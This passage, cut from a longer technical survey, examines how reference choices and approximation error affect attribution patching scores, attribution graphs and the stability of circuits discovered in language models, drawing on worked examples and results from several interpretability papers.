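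Guessing among the four argument names would give an accuracy of 0.25, so an accuracy of zero suggests that the mean values pushed the model towards a wrong name, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The training could be partly responsible, since the add-on learned to work with corrupted activations around the circuit. But circuits in the unmodified models were similarly sensitive when they left out a comparable share of edges.

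*Circuit Condensation* suggests that sensitivity grows with the share of edges replaced. The three examples fit this, since the two failed circuits kept about 1.8% and 2.5% of their models' edges and the third kept 5.7%, but three cases can't establish a trend. This would also explain the stability that Li and Subramani found, because they replaced only the circuit, roughly a tenth of the heads and MLP blocks or a much smaller share of the neurons, and left the rest of the model running normally. A test that keeps only the circuit replaces nearly everything else, so the replacement values can introduce false information in many more places.

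### The zero reference in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs also measure contributions from zero, although their formula contains no visible replacement value. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build these graphs to follow a model's computation on a single prompt. They first replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Only a few features are active on any token. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$, which can be another feature or an output logit, has the value

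$$\text{edge}(s, t) = a_s \, w_{s \to t} = (a_s - 0)\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its direct connection to the target on this prompt. This is gradient times input again, with zero as the reference.

The weight $w$ is well defined because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values on the prompt. The attention patterns determine how much each head reads from each position, and the model divides the residual stream by the normalization denominators to control the stream's size. With both frozen, each transcoder feature affects the next linearly, so setting a source to zero lowers the target's input by exactly the value of the edge.

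That exactness applies only to the frozen model. In the real model, removing a feature can also change where later heads attend, and the edge doesn't include this effect. In the sentence about Mary and John, the S-inhibition heads matter because they steer the name movers away from "John". With frozen attention, the name movers keep attending to "Mary" however that signal changes, so the attribution doesn't count its effect on where they attend. In effect, the reference for each attention pattern is its own clean value, so its displacement is zero.

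Freezing the denominators has a smaller but similar effect. Suppose the residual stream is $(3, 4)$ and the model divides it by its length, 5, to get $(0.6, 0.8)$. If we remove the 3 and keep the old denominator, the second number stays at 0.8. In the real model, the length falls to 4 and the second number rises to 1. The graph therefore misses how one feature can shrink the others by increasing the length.

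Zero is a more natural reference for a transcoder feature than for a head's output, because most features are inactive, with an activation of zero, on most tokens. However, input tokens also have edges in the graph, and their reference is a zero embedding.

Even for features, the zero reference answers a different question from a counterfactual prompt. Suppose three features connect to the logit of "Rome" when the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the alternative prompt is "The Louvre is in". With invented numbers, and the same weights for both prompts:

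| Feature | Colosseum | Louvre | Weight | Measured from zero | Measured from the Louvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous landmark | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Something in Rome | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Something in Paris | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 6 |

The landmark feature has the largest contribution when the baseline is zero, although it is equally active for both buildings. The Paris feature gets a score of zero because it is inactive on the clean prompt, but its absence is the largest reason "Rome" scores higher on this prompt than after "The Louvre". *circuit-tracer*, a software package for building attribution graphs, computes effects only for features with nonzero activations, so a graph of the Colosseum prompt alone would leave out the Paris feature.

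The zero reference and the freezing are separate choices. RelP also treats attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants in its backward pass, but it multiplies the resulting slope by the displacement from a corrupted prompt. An attribution graph could do the same, but its edges would then no longer add up to the full change between the two prompts, because attention and normalization also differ between them. A researcher can check a particular edge without freezing anything by setting the source feature to zero, or to its value on the other prompt, and rerunning the rest of the model.

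## Separating a changed question from a failed approximation

A component's attribution patching score can change with the reference for two reasons. The exact effect, which activation patching would measure, may differ between the references, or the linear estimate may be less accurate with one reference than with the other. A more accurate method helps only in the second case.

Write $E$ for the exact effect, $S$ for the score and $e = E - S$ for the error. Since $S = E - e$, the scores from two references differ by

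$$S_1 - S_2 = (E_1 - E_2) - (e_1 - e_2)$$

The first bracket is the changed question and the second is the failed approximation. For example, if the metric is $a^2$ and the clean value is 3, the slope there is 6. With a reference of 2, the exact effect is $9 - 4 = 5$ and the score is $1 \times 6 = 6$, so the error (exact effect minus score) is −1. With a reference of 0, the exact effect is 9, the score is 18 and the error is −9. Moving the reference from 2 to 0 raises the score by 12, of which 4 comes from the change in the exact effect and 8 from the change in the error.

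| Metric and clean value | Reference moves | Change in exact effect | Change in error | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3a + 2b$ at $(2, 4)$, score of $b$ | 0 to 3 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| $a^2$ at 3 | 2 to 0 | 4 | −8 | 12 |
| $a^2$ at 3 | $\sqrt5$ to $-\sqrt5$ | 0 | −26.8 | 26.8 |
| $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a)$ at 2 | 1.5 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the linear model, changing the reference changes the question, but the score has no error. The third row shows the opposite. In the last row, the exact effect rises from 0 to 1 while the score stays at zero, because the function is flat at the clean value. So a score that stays the same when the reference changes doesn't prove that the reference is irrelevant.

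A researcher can distinguish a changed question from a failed approximation by running activation patching with both references, which is practical if only a few components have changed rank. Scores that use the clean gradient should be compared with the replacement experiment, and scores that use the corrupted gradient with the restoration experiment. Otherwise, the measured approximation error will include the difference between replacing and restoring.

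### The error term

Let $d$ be the displacement. Patching moves the activation from $a$ to $a - d$, and a Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

$$M(a - d) = M(a) - \nabla_a M \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d + R$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the activation moves. $R$ is the remainder. The exact effect is $M(a) - M(a-d)$, and $\nabla_a M \cdot d$ is the attribution patching score, so

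$$e = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d - R$$

If the Hessian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between the two values, then $|R| \le L\|d\|^3/6$. The second derivative of $a^2$ is 2 everywhere, so $R$ is zero and the error is $-d^2$, which gives the −1 and −9 above.

Doubling a displacement in the same direction doubles the score but multiplies the quadratic term by four, so the error tends to grow faster than the score as the reference gets further away. Direction also matters, so the closer of two references doesn't always give the better estimate. If the metric is $a_1 + a_2^2$, a displacement of $(5, 0)$ produces no error, while the shorter displacement $(0, 1)$ produces an error of −1.

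In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that attribution patching was accurate for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP. Replacing the whole residual stream is a large change, and layer normalization makes the approximation worse. Suppose the stream is $(3, 4)$, the model divides it by its length to get $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the metric is the first number. With $(-3, -4)$ as the reference, the metric falls from 0.6 to −0.6, an exact effect of 1.2. But the attribution score is zero, because the reference lies along the same line as the stream, and a small movement along that line changes only the stream's length, which the division cancels.

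Nanda also describes a case where a linear estimate's error can be useful. Activation patching can fail to show the importance of a name mover head because backup heads compensate for the change, but a linear estimate may not capture that compensation and may still give the head a high score.

### Curvature at the component and after it

Suppose a neuron's input $z$ passes through an activation function $f$, and the rest of the network turns the result into the metric $g(f(z))$. The second derivative of the metric is

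$$g''(f(z))\, f'(z)^2 + g'(f(z))\, f''(z)$$

The first error term comes from the network after the neuron, and the second comes from the neuron's own activation function. An attention head's output has no activation function, so its score has only the first error term, which comes from later attention, MLPs, normalization and the metric.

*When Attribution Patching Lies*, by Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang, argues that the downstream network is also the main source of approximation error for MLP neurons. Across three model families, the second derivative of the metric was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the activation function, and the two had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting scores with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

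This evidence is weaker than it looks because the local correction uses $f''(z)$ without the factor $g'(f(z))$, which differs greatly between neurons. The correlation could therefore be near zero even if the activation function caused all the curvature.

Two other results in the same paper suggest that a neuron's own activation function causes most of its error. Kramár and colleagues point out that patching a neuron before rather than after its activation function does not change the exact effect. Yet in Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and Wang measured a median error of 35.4% when they patched before the function and 6.2% when they patched after it. They also measured an error of 33.3% for neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M with a single raw logit as the metric, even though almost nothing nonlinear follows those neurons.

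The downstream explanation thus holds for attention heads, while for neurons the simplest improvement is to patch after the activation function. The downstream explanation also fits estimates of $L$ for attention heads in GPT-2. The median estimate fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, which has little of the network after it. In Gemma-2-2B, the median did not decline steadily.

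### A correction and a warning score

Zhang and Wang tested models from five families, from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B. For the indirect-object task, they swapped the names. For Greater-Than and factual recall, they replaced one early token with a random one. They used the log-probability of the correct next token as the metric and measured the true effects with exact activation patching.

Their correction subtracts the quadratic term from the score:

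$$\text{corrected score} = \nabla_a M \cdot d - \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

(They define the displacement and the effect in the opposite order, so their formula has a plus sign.) The correction needs only the Hessian's product with the displacement, which avoids the heavy computation of building the full Hessian. Differentiating $\nabla_a M \cdot d$ once more gives this product, so the method takes one additional backward pass. In the $a^2$ example, the corrected scores are $6 - 1 = 5$ and $18 - 9 = 9$, which are exact.

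The size of the quadratic term relative to the score also serves as a warning, which the paper calls the reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|d^\top H d|}{2\,|\nabla_a M \cdot d|}$$

A high value means the estimate is unreliable. A value near 1 means the correction is about as large as the score, so it could reduce the score to zero or double it. The two references in the example have values of 1/6 and 1/2.

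On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components with a relative error above 50%. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had an error that large. The score is useful for choosing which components to check, but a flag at this threshold is not enough to conclude that the error is large.

Attribution patching ranked head L4H11 in GPT-2 small too low purely because the approximation failed, since the reference stayed the same throughout. With a name swap on 50 prompts, the head's exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest among 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 26 heads would have missed it. The head's reliability score of 1.32 was a clear sign that the estimate might be wrong. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404, about half the true effect, and the rank to 12th.

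The correction can also increase the error. Take the metric $a^3$, with a clean value of 1 and a reference of −1. The exact effect is 2 and the score is $2 \times 3 = 6$. The quadratic term is $\tfrac12 \times 6 \times 2^2 = 12$, and subtracting it gives a corrected score of −6, which doubles the error from 4 to 8. The correction assumes that the curvature at the clean value holds along the whole path, but the curvature falls to zero at $a = 0$ and then becomes negative.

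Splitting the path into shorter steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at the start of each reduces this problem. In the example, two steps give 0 and four give 1.5. Doubling the number of steps divides the error by four, which matches the bound on the remainder.

Zhang and Wang saw the same overshoot on indirect objects in Pythia-410M. They averaged the errors of the five components with the largest exact effects and divided by the range of all the exact effects. One correction raised this relative error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%. On the same task in Llama-3.1-8B, one correction reduced it from 19.8% to 8.4%, and five steps reduced it to 3.5%.

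### Errors with different references

The paper also compares zero and resampled reference values directly. The figures for this comparison are median errors over components, so they aren't comparable with the averages for the five largest effects.

| Model and task | Zero | Zero, corrected | Resampling | Resampling, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 13.2% | 2.2% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
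| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 9.4% | 4.7% | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 19.2% | 4.1% | 17.0% | 3.5% |

No reference gives the smallest error everywhere. On the same task, the zero reference has nearly three times the error of resampling in GPT-2 small but less error than resampling in Pythia-410M. In Gemma-2-2B, the two have similar errors. A reference that works well in one model could easily be the worse choice in another.

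In a separate check on Gemma-2-2B, corrupting with a single random token gave a lower median error, 7.4%. The same kind of corruption gave 42.6% in Pythia-1B, although that run was small and had unusually large displacements. This fits the Taylor argument, in which the error depends more on the size of the displacement than on the type of reference.

The correction reduces the gap in error between zero and resampling from 8.3 percentage points to 1.3 in GPT-2 small, but the gap stays at almost 4 points in Pythia-410M. These errors concern only the second bracket of the decomposition. Each compares a score with the exact effect for the same reference, so the table can't show how much the exact effects differ between zero and resampling.

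Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching was only somewhat less efficient at finding the largest effects when the clean and corrupted prompts were two unrelated passages. They speculated that their results would carry over to zero and mean ablation. Both the finding and the speculation are compatible with the GPT-2 figures, because Kramár and colleagues evaluated how well the method ranked components, not how accurately it estimated the size of each effect.

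### What integrated gradients repairs

Integrated gradients can remove the approximation error completely if only one component moves. The researcher keeps every other input to the later layers at its clean value, moves one activation from its reference to its clean value, and averages the gradient on the way:

$$d \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a M\big(a^{\text{ref}} + \alpha d\big)\, d\alpha = M(a^{\text{clean}}) - M(a^{\text{ref}})$$

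The right-hand side is the exact activation-patching effect. For $a^2$ with a reference of 0, the average slope is 3 and the displacement is 3, so their product is the correct effect, 9. The only remaining error comes from averaging the slope over a limited number of points.

| Error for the five largest effects | Attribution patching | Five-step correction | Per-component IG, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
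| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

The first row is what we would expect. The other two are puzzling, because both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang increased the number of IG points from 10 to 35, but the error was still 18.5%. On Gemma-2-2B, two different methods stopped at almost the same error. Both methods may have missed a sharp change along the path. The estimates and the measured effects may also refer to slightly different interventions, in which case some of the reported error isn't caused by curvature.

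Per-component IG also takes too much compute to be a useful shortcut. With ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, it takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task by the paper's estimate. Activation patching measures the same effects directly with only 1,024 forward passes.

EAP-IG needs less computation because it moves all the activations together, so five points are enough for the whole network. But it measures something different from per-component IG. In the earlier product $ab$ with a reference of $(0, 0)$, per-component IG gives each feature its exact replacement effect of 2, while ordinary IG moves both features together and divides the total change between them, giving each 1.

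Adding more points to the joint path can't raise the score from 1 to 2. Part of the gap between an EAP-IG score and an exact effect therefore comes from how components interact rather than from approximation error, and this part can also change with the reference.

The second-order correction has the same trade-off. Correcting one component in isolation takes at least one extra backward pass, which uses more compute than the forward pass that would measure the component's effect exactly. Zhang and Wang describe a version that uses less compute by moving all components together and taking each one's share of the result. This version can introduce an error into a score that was already exact. In the product, $a$ has no curvature of its own, so an isolated correction leaves its score at the exact value of 2. In the joint calculation, its share of $d^\top H d$ is 2, and subtracting half of this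 gives 1, the same answer as ordinary IG.

More accurate individual scores don't guarantee a better circuit. Hanna and colleagues built circuits from exact activation-patching scores to see what EAP would achieve without approximation error. These circuits sometimes beat those from both EAP and EAP-IG but were still imperfect, because scoring each edge separately ignores how edges interact. On the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the five-step correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both circuit measures in five of six settings. The exception was the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG had a performance ratio of 3.29 and the correction had 2.15.

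### AtP* and learned corrections

AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to repair attribution patching. It targets two failures that hide important components. One is flat attention weights, which its fix for keys and queries addresses.

The other failure occurs when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, so its exact effect is 0.5. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is $5 - 4.95 = 0.05$, ten times too small. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute scores. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, the two effects no longer nearly cancel.

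This recovered some important neurons in Pythia-12B. Of the three largest, one had a direct effect about 5 times its total effect and another about 12 times, as the explanation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. The benefit shrinks when a researcher averages over many prompts, since effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

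Zhang and Wang reimplemented AtP* and compared it with their own correction on Pythia-410M. For attention heads, AtP* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and their correction reduced it to 1.0%. For neurons patched before the activation function, the error was 35.2% with attribution patching, 33.8% with AtP* and 11.7% with the correction. This comparison is somewhat unfair to AtP*, which is meant to find large effects that a researcher will then check with exact patching. Kramár and colleagues worry more about missing large effects than about false positives, which the check removes.

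The most recent approach learns the errors from data. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, published in October 2026, introduces Guided-AP. It relies on the observation that the errors of many components on one prompt tend to have the same sign. The method works as follows:

1. Run attribution patching on all components.
2. Measure the exact effects of a small sample that includes components with low, medium and high scores.
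3. Add the sample's median error to the score of every unmeasured component.
4. Spend the remaining measurements on the components with the largest scores.

With 256 measurements per layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error for MLP neurons by 17–26% in Gemma-2-9B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B. These reductions are relative to a method that spent the same computing time measuring the highest-scoring components and corrected only those. The sample has to be representative, because using the median error of the highest-scoring components instead increased the average error in eight of nine settings. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma-2-9B, so Guided-AP mostly improves the accuracy of the remaining scores.

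Errors can also recur across prompts. The paper measured the exact effects of some attention heads on earlier prompts, then used the approximation's average errors on those heads to correct average effects on new prompts. For factual recall, this reduced the error by 75–79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For identifying indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because the method had measured heads mainly on prompts where their scores were large.

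A correction learned with one reference may not work with another, because the error depends on the displacement. For $a^2$, the error was −1 with a reference of 2 and −9 with a reference of 0. A researcher who changes the corrupted prompt should therefore measure a new sample.

### What a perfect correction leaves

Suppose a method removed the error for every reference. Then $e_1$ and $e_2$ would both be zero, and the decomposition would become

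$$S_1 - S_2 = E_1 - E_2$$

Even with a perfect correction, the scores could differ between references. In the $a^2$ example, the score is 5 with a reference of 2 and 9 with a reference of 0, and both are correct for their reference. As in the linear model, changing the reference can even reverse a ranking.

Real models show the same dependence. Zhang and Nanda found different peaks in patching effects for factual recall when they corrupted the prompt with noise than when they substituted another subject's name. They used exact patching, so a better gradient approximation could not remove this difference. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* notes that activation patching measures effects relative to a chosen intervention and metric.

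If two references give different rankings, the researcher can exactly patch the disputed components under each reference. If the exact effects agree, at least one of the estimates is wrong, and the researcher can correct it or report the exact values instead. If the exact effects differ, the researcher has to decide which comparison the explanation is about.

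## How much a discovered circuit changes with the counterfactual

Researchers usually average scores over many prompts, keep the edges with the highest averages and report those edges as a circuit. Averaging and selection can each turn a small change in scores into a large change in the circuit, so two corrupted prompts can produce circuits with few edges in common even if most scores barely change.

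### From scores to a circuit

Averaging can magnify a change when an edge helps on some prompts and hurts on others. If an edge scores 2 on half the prompts and −1.8 on the other half, its average is 0.1. Changing the corrupted prompts so that the −1.8 becomes −1.4 triples the average to 0.3. Scores also tend to be larger on prompts where the corruption changes the metric more, so a new kind of corruption can change which prompts contribute most to the average.

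The cut-off then turns a continuous score into a yes or no. If the 100th edge scores 0.0201 and the 101st scores 0.0199, a change of about 1% can swap them. When two circuits have $k$ edges each and $s$ of them differ, the Jaccard index is

$$J = \frac{k - s}{k + s}$$

Replacing 28 edges out of 100 gives $72/128$, or 0.56.

The search procedure also contributes to the change. Méloux and colleagues start with the 30 edges that have the highest absolute scores and add more, up to 2,000, until a path connects the input to the output. Their greedy method also removes edges that lead nowhere, so losing one edge can remove several others.

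### Exact effects vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on indirect object identification, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. In subject-verb agreement, the model is given a noun phrase and must continue with a verb in the matching form. The corrupted prompt switches the noun between singular and plural.

They first checked whether the gradient approximation causes the instability. For each edge in GPT-2 small, they compared exact patching effects with EAP scores on individual prompts. The exact effects also varied a lot from prompt to prompt, so a circuit found from a limited sample of prompts would be uncertain even without approximation error.

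On the indirect-object task, EAP scores had a smaller average and a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, but their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the size of the average) was consistently higher. With invented numbers, an exact effect might average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the EAP score 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.12, giving coefficients of 2 and 3. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error would then be 20% of the average for the exact effect and 30% for EAP. Exact patching would make the ranking more reliable, though still not certain.

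### Changing the amount of noise

In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues corrupted inputs for the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks by adding noise to the embeddings of the relevant tokens. They kept the noise's direction fixed and varied its amplitude across nine values from 0.01 to 5.

As the noise got stronger, the circuits generally overlapped less and reproduced the model's predictions less well. Above an amplitude of 0.5, they became more stable again but performed poorly. The coefficient of variation of the overlap, which measures its spread relative to its average, peaked at an amplitude of around 0.2 when averaged over the two tasks. The average overlap wasn't necessarily lowest there.

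The formulas suggest a reason for the peak, though Méloux and colleagues don't explain it. Very weak noise changes activations almost in proportion to its amplitude, so doubling the amplitude roughly doubles every displacement and leaves the ranking unchanged. Very strong noise probably destroys the relevant information on nearly every prompt. At amplitudes in between, attention may shift on some prompts but not others. Méloux and colleagues recommend 0.2 as a starting point for stress tests on GPT-2 small because it exposes instability while the circuits still work fairly well. The best amplitude for another model could easily differ, since embeddings vary in size.

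### Changing only the replacement value

Méloux and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on the same data with different replacement values. The table below shows the settings that differ only in whether the replacement values were activations from the corrupted prompt, their mean, or a separate mean for each token position. Each entry is the Jaccard overlap with a "median circuit", followed by the number of edges. The last column shows the average overlap between pairs of circuits when only the sample of prompts changed.

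| Model and task | Corrupted prompt | Mean | Mean by position | Resampled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.571 (16) | 1.000 (28) | 0.298 (33) | 0.33 |
| Llama-Instruct, indirect objects | 0.182 (7) | 0.182 (7) | 1.000 (6) | 0.34 |
| Llama-Instruct, verb agreement | 1.000 (25) | 0.960 (24) | 0.808 (22) | 0.69 |
| Llama, indirect objects | 1.000 (7) | 0.714 (5) | 0.500 (8) | 0.39 |
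| Llama, verb agreement | 1.000 (26) | 1.000 (26) | 0.962 (25) | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 1.000 (20) | 1.000 (20) | 0.783 (21) | 0.67 |

The median circuit is one of the circuits being compared, so a value of 1.000 doesn't mean its replacement rule is correct. The set also includes circuits from other attribution methods, and a different set could have produced a different median.

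In the Greater-Than row, the mean gives a circuit of 28 edges and the corrupted prompt gives one of 16. Their overlap is 0.571, or $16/28$, so the larger circuit must contain all 16 edges of the smaller one. Switching from the mean to the corrupted prompt therefore dropped 12 edges and added none. Using position-specific means changed the circuit more, leaving only 14 edges shared with the median circuit. The position-specific circuit's predictions also differed from the full model's on 41% of prompts, compared with 19% and 20% for the other two.

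The edge counts imply that the overlap between the corrupted-prompt and position-mean circuits is between 0.04 and 0.40, but the table doesn't give the exact value.

Méloux and colleagues summarize this experiment with a range of 0.086 to 1 for Greater-Than. The 0.086 comes from a ten-edge circuit that used corrupted-prompt activations and took the median of the scores over prompts, while the median circuit used mean activations and summed the scores. The 0.086 therefore doesn't measure the effect of the replacement rule alone.

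These circuits are very small, so a few edges can change the overlap a lot. On indirect objects in the instruction-tuned Llama, a circuit of six edges and one of seven share two edges, which gives an overlap of 0.182. Many of the circuits also reproduce the full model's behavior poorly. In the instruction-tuned Llama, they disagreed with the full model on about 70–80% of indirect-object prompts and about 75% of verb-agreement prompts. High overlap on verb agreement therefore shows that the procedure is fairly repeatable on that task, but not that it found the mechanism.

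### The resampling floor

To judge how much a new reference changes a circuit, we can compare the overlap between circuits from the old and new references with the overlap between circuits found using one reference on two samples of the same kind of prompt. Even an overlap as low as 0.57 between circuits from different references might be no lower than the overlap from resampling alone, in which case we couldn't distinguish the effect of the reference from that of the sample.

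To measure how much circuits vary when the type of counterfactual stays the same, Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling, drawing prompts at random from the original dataset with repeats allowed. They found a new circuit for each draw and compared every pair. The average overlap across models and tasks was 0.561. That average includes GPT-2 small on verb agreement, where every circuit consisted of the same single edge, so the overlap was 1. Without this case, the average is about 0.50.

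Most of the changes in the table above are smaller than those from resampling. For Greater-Than, the overlap between the corrupted-prompt and mean circuits is 0.571, well above the floor of 0.33, but the overlap with position-specific means is 0.298, slightly below it. For verb agreement in the same model, the overlaps of 0.960 and 0.808 both exceed the floor of 0.69. The only other overlap below its floor is 0.182 for indirect objects, which could easily be chance because resampled circuits varied so much on that task.

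This is only a rough comparison. The replacement test kept the data fixed, so the new rule caused the differences on that dataset, but they might not recur on another sample. The overlaps with a median circuit may also be higher than those between arbitrary pairs, because the median is a central member of its set.

In a fairer test, the researcher would find circuits on, say, ten resampled datasets with each of two references, then compare the average overlap between circuits that share a reference with the average between circuits that don't, at the same circuit size. If the averages were 0.56 and 0.54, changing the reference would add little to the variation from resampling. If they were 0.56 and 0.20, the effect of the reference would be much larger than the sampling noise.

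The floor also depends on how the researcher resamples. Average overlap was 0.790 when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets and 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts. Surprisingly, new prompts gave more stable circuits than repeated draws from one dataset. On indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 15% of prompts when the datasets were generated and 66% when they were bootstrapped. The generated prompts therefore probably differed from the original dataset in other ways. The replacement test used the original dataset, so the bootstrap values are the right floor for it.

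How much circuits overlap when only the examples change varies between projects. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds steering vectors from circuits, reports edge overlaps of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy between two draws of examples on Gemma-2-2B. The steering vectors changed much less, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, because each vector averages over many features. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 across three random seeds and different subsets of prompts. If changing the counterfactual gave an overlap of 0.75, that would therefore be unremarkable in *CircuitSteer* but a noticeable change in the animacy study.

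To judge whether a circuit is stable when the reference changes, researchers also need to know how much circuits for unrelated tasks overlap. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG on the Gemma-2 models and kept 10% of the heads and MLP blocks for each task. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00, and those for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical. Circuits of MLP neurons overlapped by at most 0.12 between tasks. An overlap of 0.7 after a change of reference would therefore be strong evidence of stability for neurons but very weak evidence for heads and blocks.

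### Circuit size can dominate the overlap

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the reference together with the rest of the procedure. It searched for indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small using combinations of attribution methods, replacement rules, corrupted prompts, metrics, cut-offs, prompt variants and samples. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit under the study's selection rule. The median overlap between pairs of these circuits was 4%.

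The 4% figure looks far worse than the results from Méloux and colleagues partly because it also measures differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their Jaccard index is only 0.001. Comparisons between these two sizes alone make up 18% of all pairs.

The reference accounts for much of the difference in circuit size. Mahale attributes 78.8% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size to the interaction between the replacement rule and the corrupted prompt. The cut-off depended on the metric, so changing the reference could change how many edges a circuit needed to meet it.

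Mahale also classified each circuit by whether most of it lay in early, middle or late layers. Two discovered circuits chosen at random disagreed on this classification 57% of the time, but only 27% of the time when they had the same number of edges. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 38% of the time. The discovered circuits were more consistent than chance, but the choice of settings still mattered when size was held constant.

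### A different weighting of the same path

Some of the instability comes from how EAP-IG combines gradients. Wu and colleagues keep the corrupted prompt and the path through the embeddings but replace the score with conductance. Divide the path from the corrupted to the clean prompt into $K$ steps. Let $z^k$ be the output of the sending component at point $k$, and let $g^k$ be the gradient at the receiving component. Then

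$$\text{conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (z^{k+1} - z^k) \cdot g^k$$

EAP-IG instead multiplies the total displacement by the unweighted average of the gradients. The two scores are equal if the activation moves by the same amount in every step.

Wu and colleagues give an example with two branches whose effects add up. The first activation moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, with slopes of 1, 0 and 1. Its exact effect is 2/3, because the large middle movement has no effect on the metric. Conductance gives 2/3 as well. EAP-IG multiplies the total displacement of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 10/9. The second activation moves by 1 in each step with a constant slope of 1/3, so both scores correctly give 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the branches in the wrong order. (Wu and colleagues print both EAP-IG scores three times too large, but this doesn't affect the order.)

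Conductance provably ranks branches correctly whenever the metric is a sum of separate functions, one for each branch. The proof doesn't cover metrics where branches interact, such as the earlier product $ab$.

To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They used GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues, and searched separately for each template. Circuits found with conductance overlapped about as much as those found with EAP-IG, or more, but were not consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues suggest that replacing the edges outside a circuit moves the activations off the path used to compute the scores, which could hide the benefit of better weights.

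Conductance is a good way to reduce sampling noise, and it should make real differences between references easier to detect. Its scores still depend on the reference, because both the activation changes and the gradients depend on the corrupted prompt.

### Different templates, different circuits

Prompt wording is a larger problem when comparing corrupted prompts. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues' circuits for single verb-agreement sentences fell into two groups by template, and overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also differed between templates on the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia-160M, although most of the Greater-Than circuits changed gradually from one template to the next instead of forming clear groups.

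A circuit from one template can fail badly on another. In one pair of agreement sentences, the circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126. On the second sentence, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form. The difference was 0.07 with that sentence's own circuit, but with the first sentence's circuit, the wrong form was more probable by 0.22.

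Wu and colleagues conclude that a model may have no single circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. The verb-agreement results don't fully separate wording from corruption, though, because the templates differ in which word changes:

| Clean template | Word that the corrupted prompt changes |
|---|---|
| "The [singular noun] from the [plural noun]" | The first noun |
| "The [plural noun] that the [singular noun]" | The second noun |
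| "The [singular noun] that [singular verb] the [noun]" | The first noun and its verb |

When only the first noun changes, the model has to carry information from an earlier position to the end of the prompt, but when the last noun changes, the new information is already there. The displacements would therefore differ even if the model used the same mechanism for both sentences. The indirect-object templates are a cleaner test of wording because each one replaces the repeated name with a third name.

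The same problem can affect a comparison of corrupted prompts. If a researcher tests a name swap on one set of templates and three unrelated names on another, any difference between the circuits could come from the wording of the templates. The researcher should apply both corruptions to each sentence and compare the circuits within each template before averaging. If a dataset mixes templates, their proportions should be the same for both corruptions.

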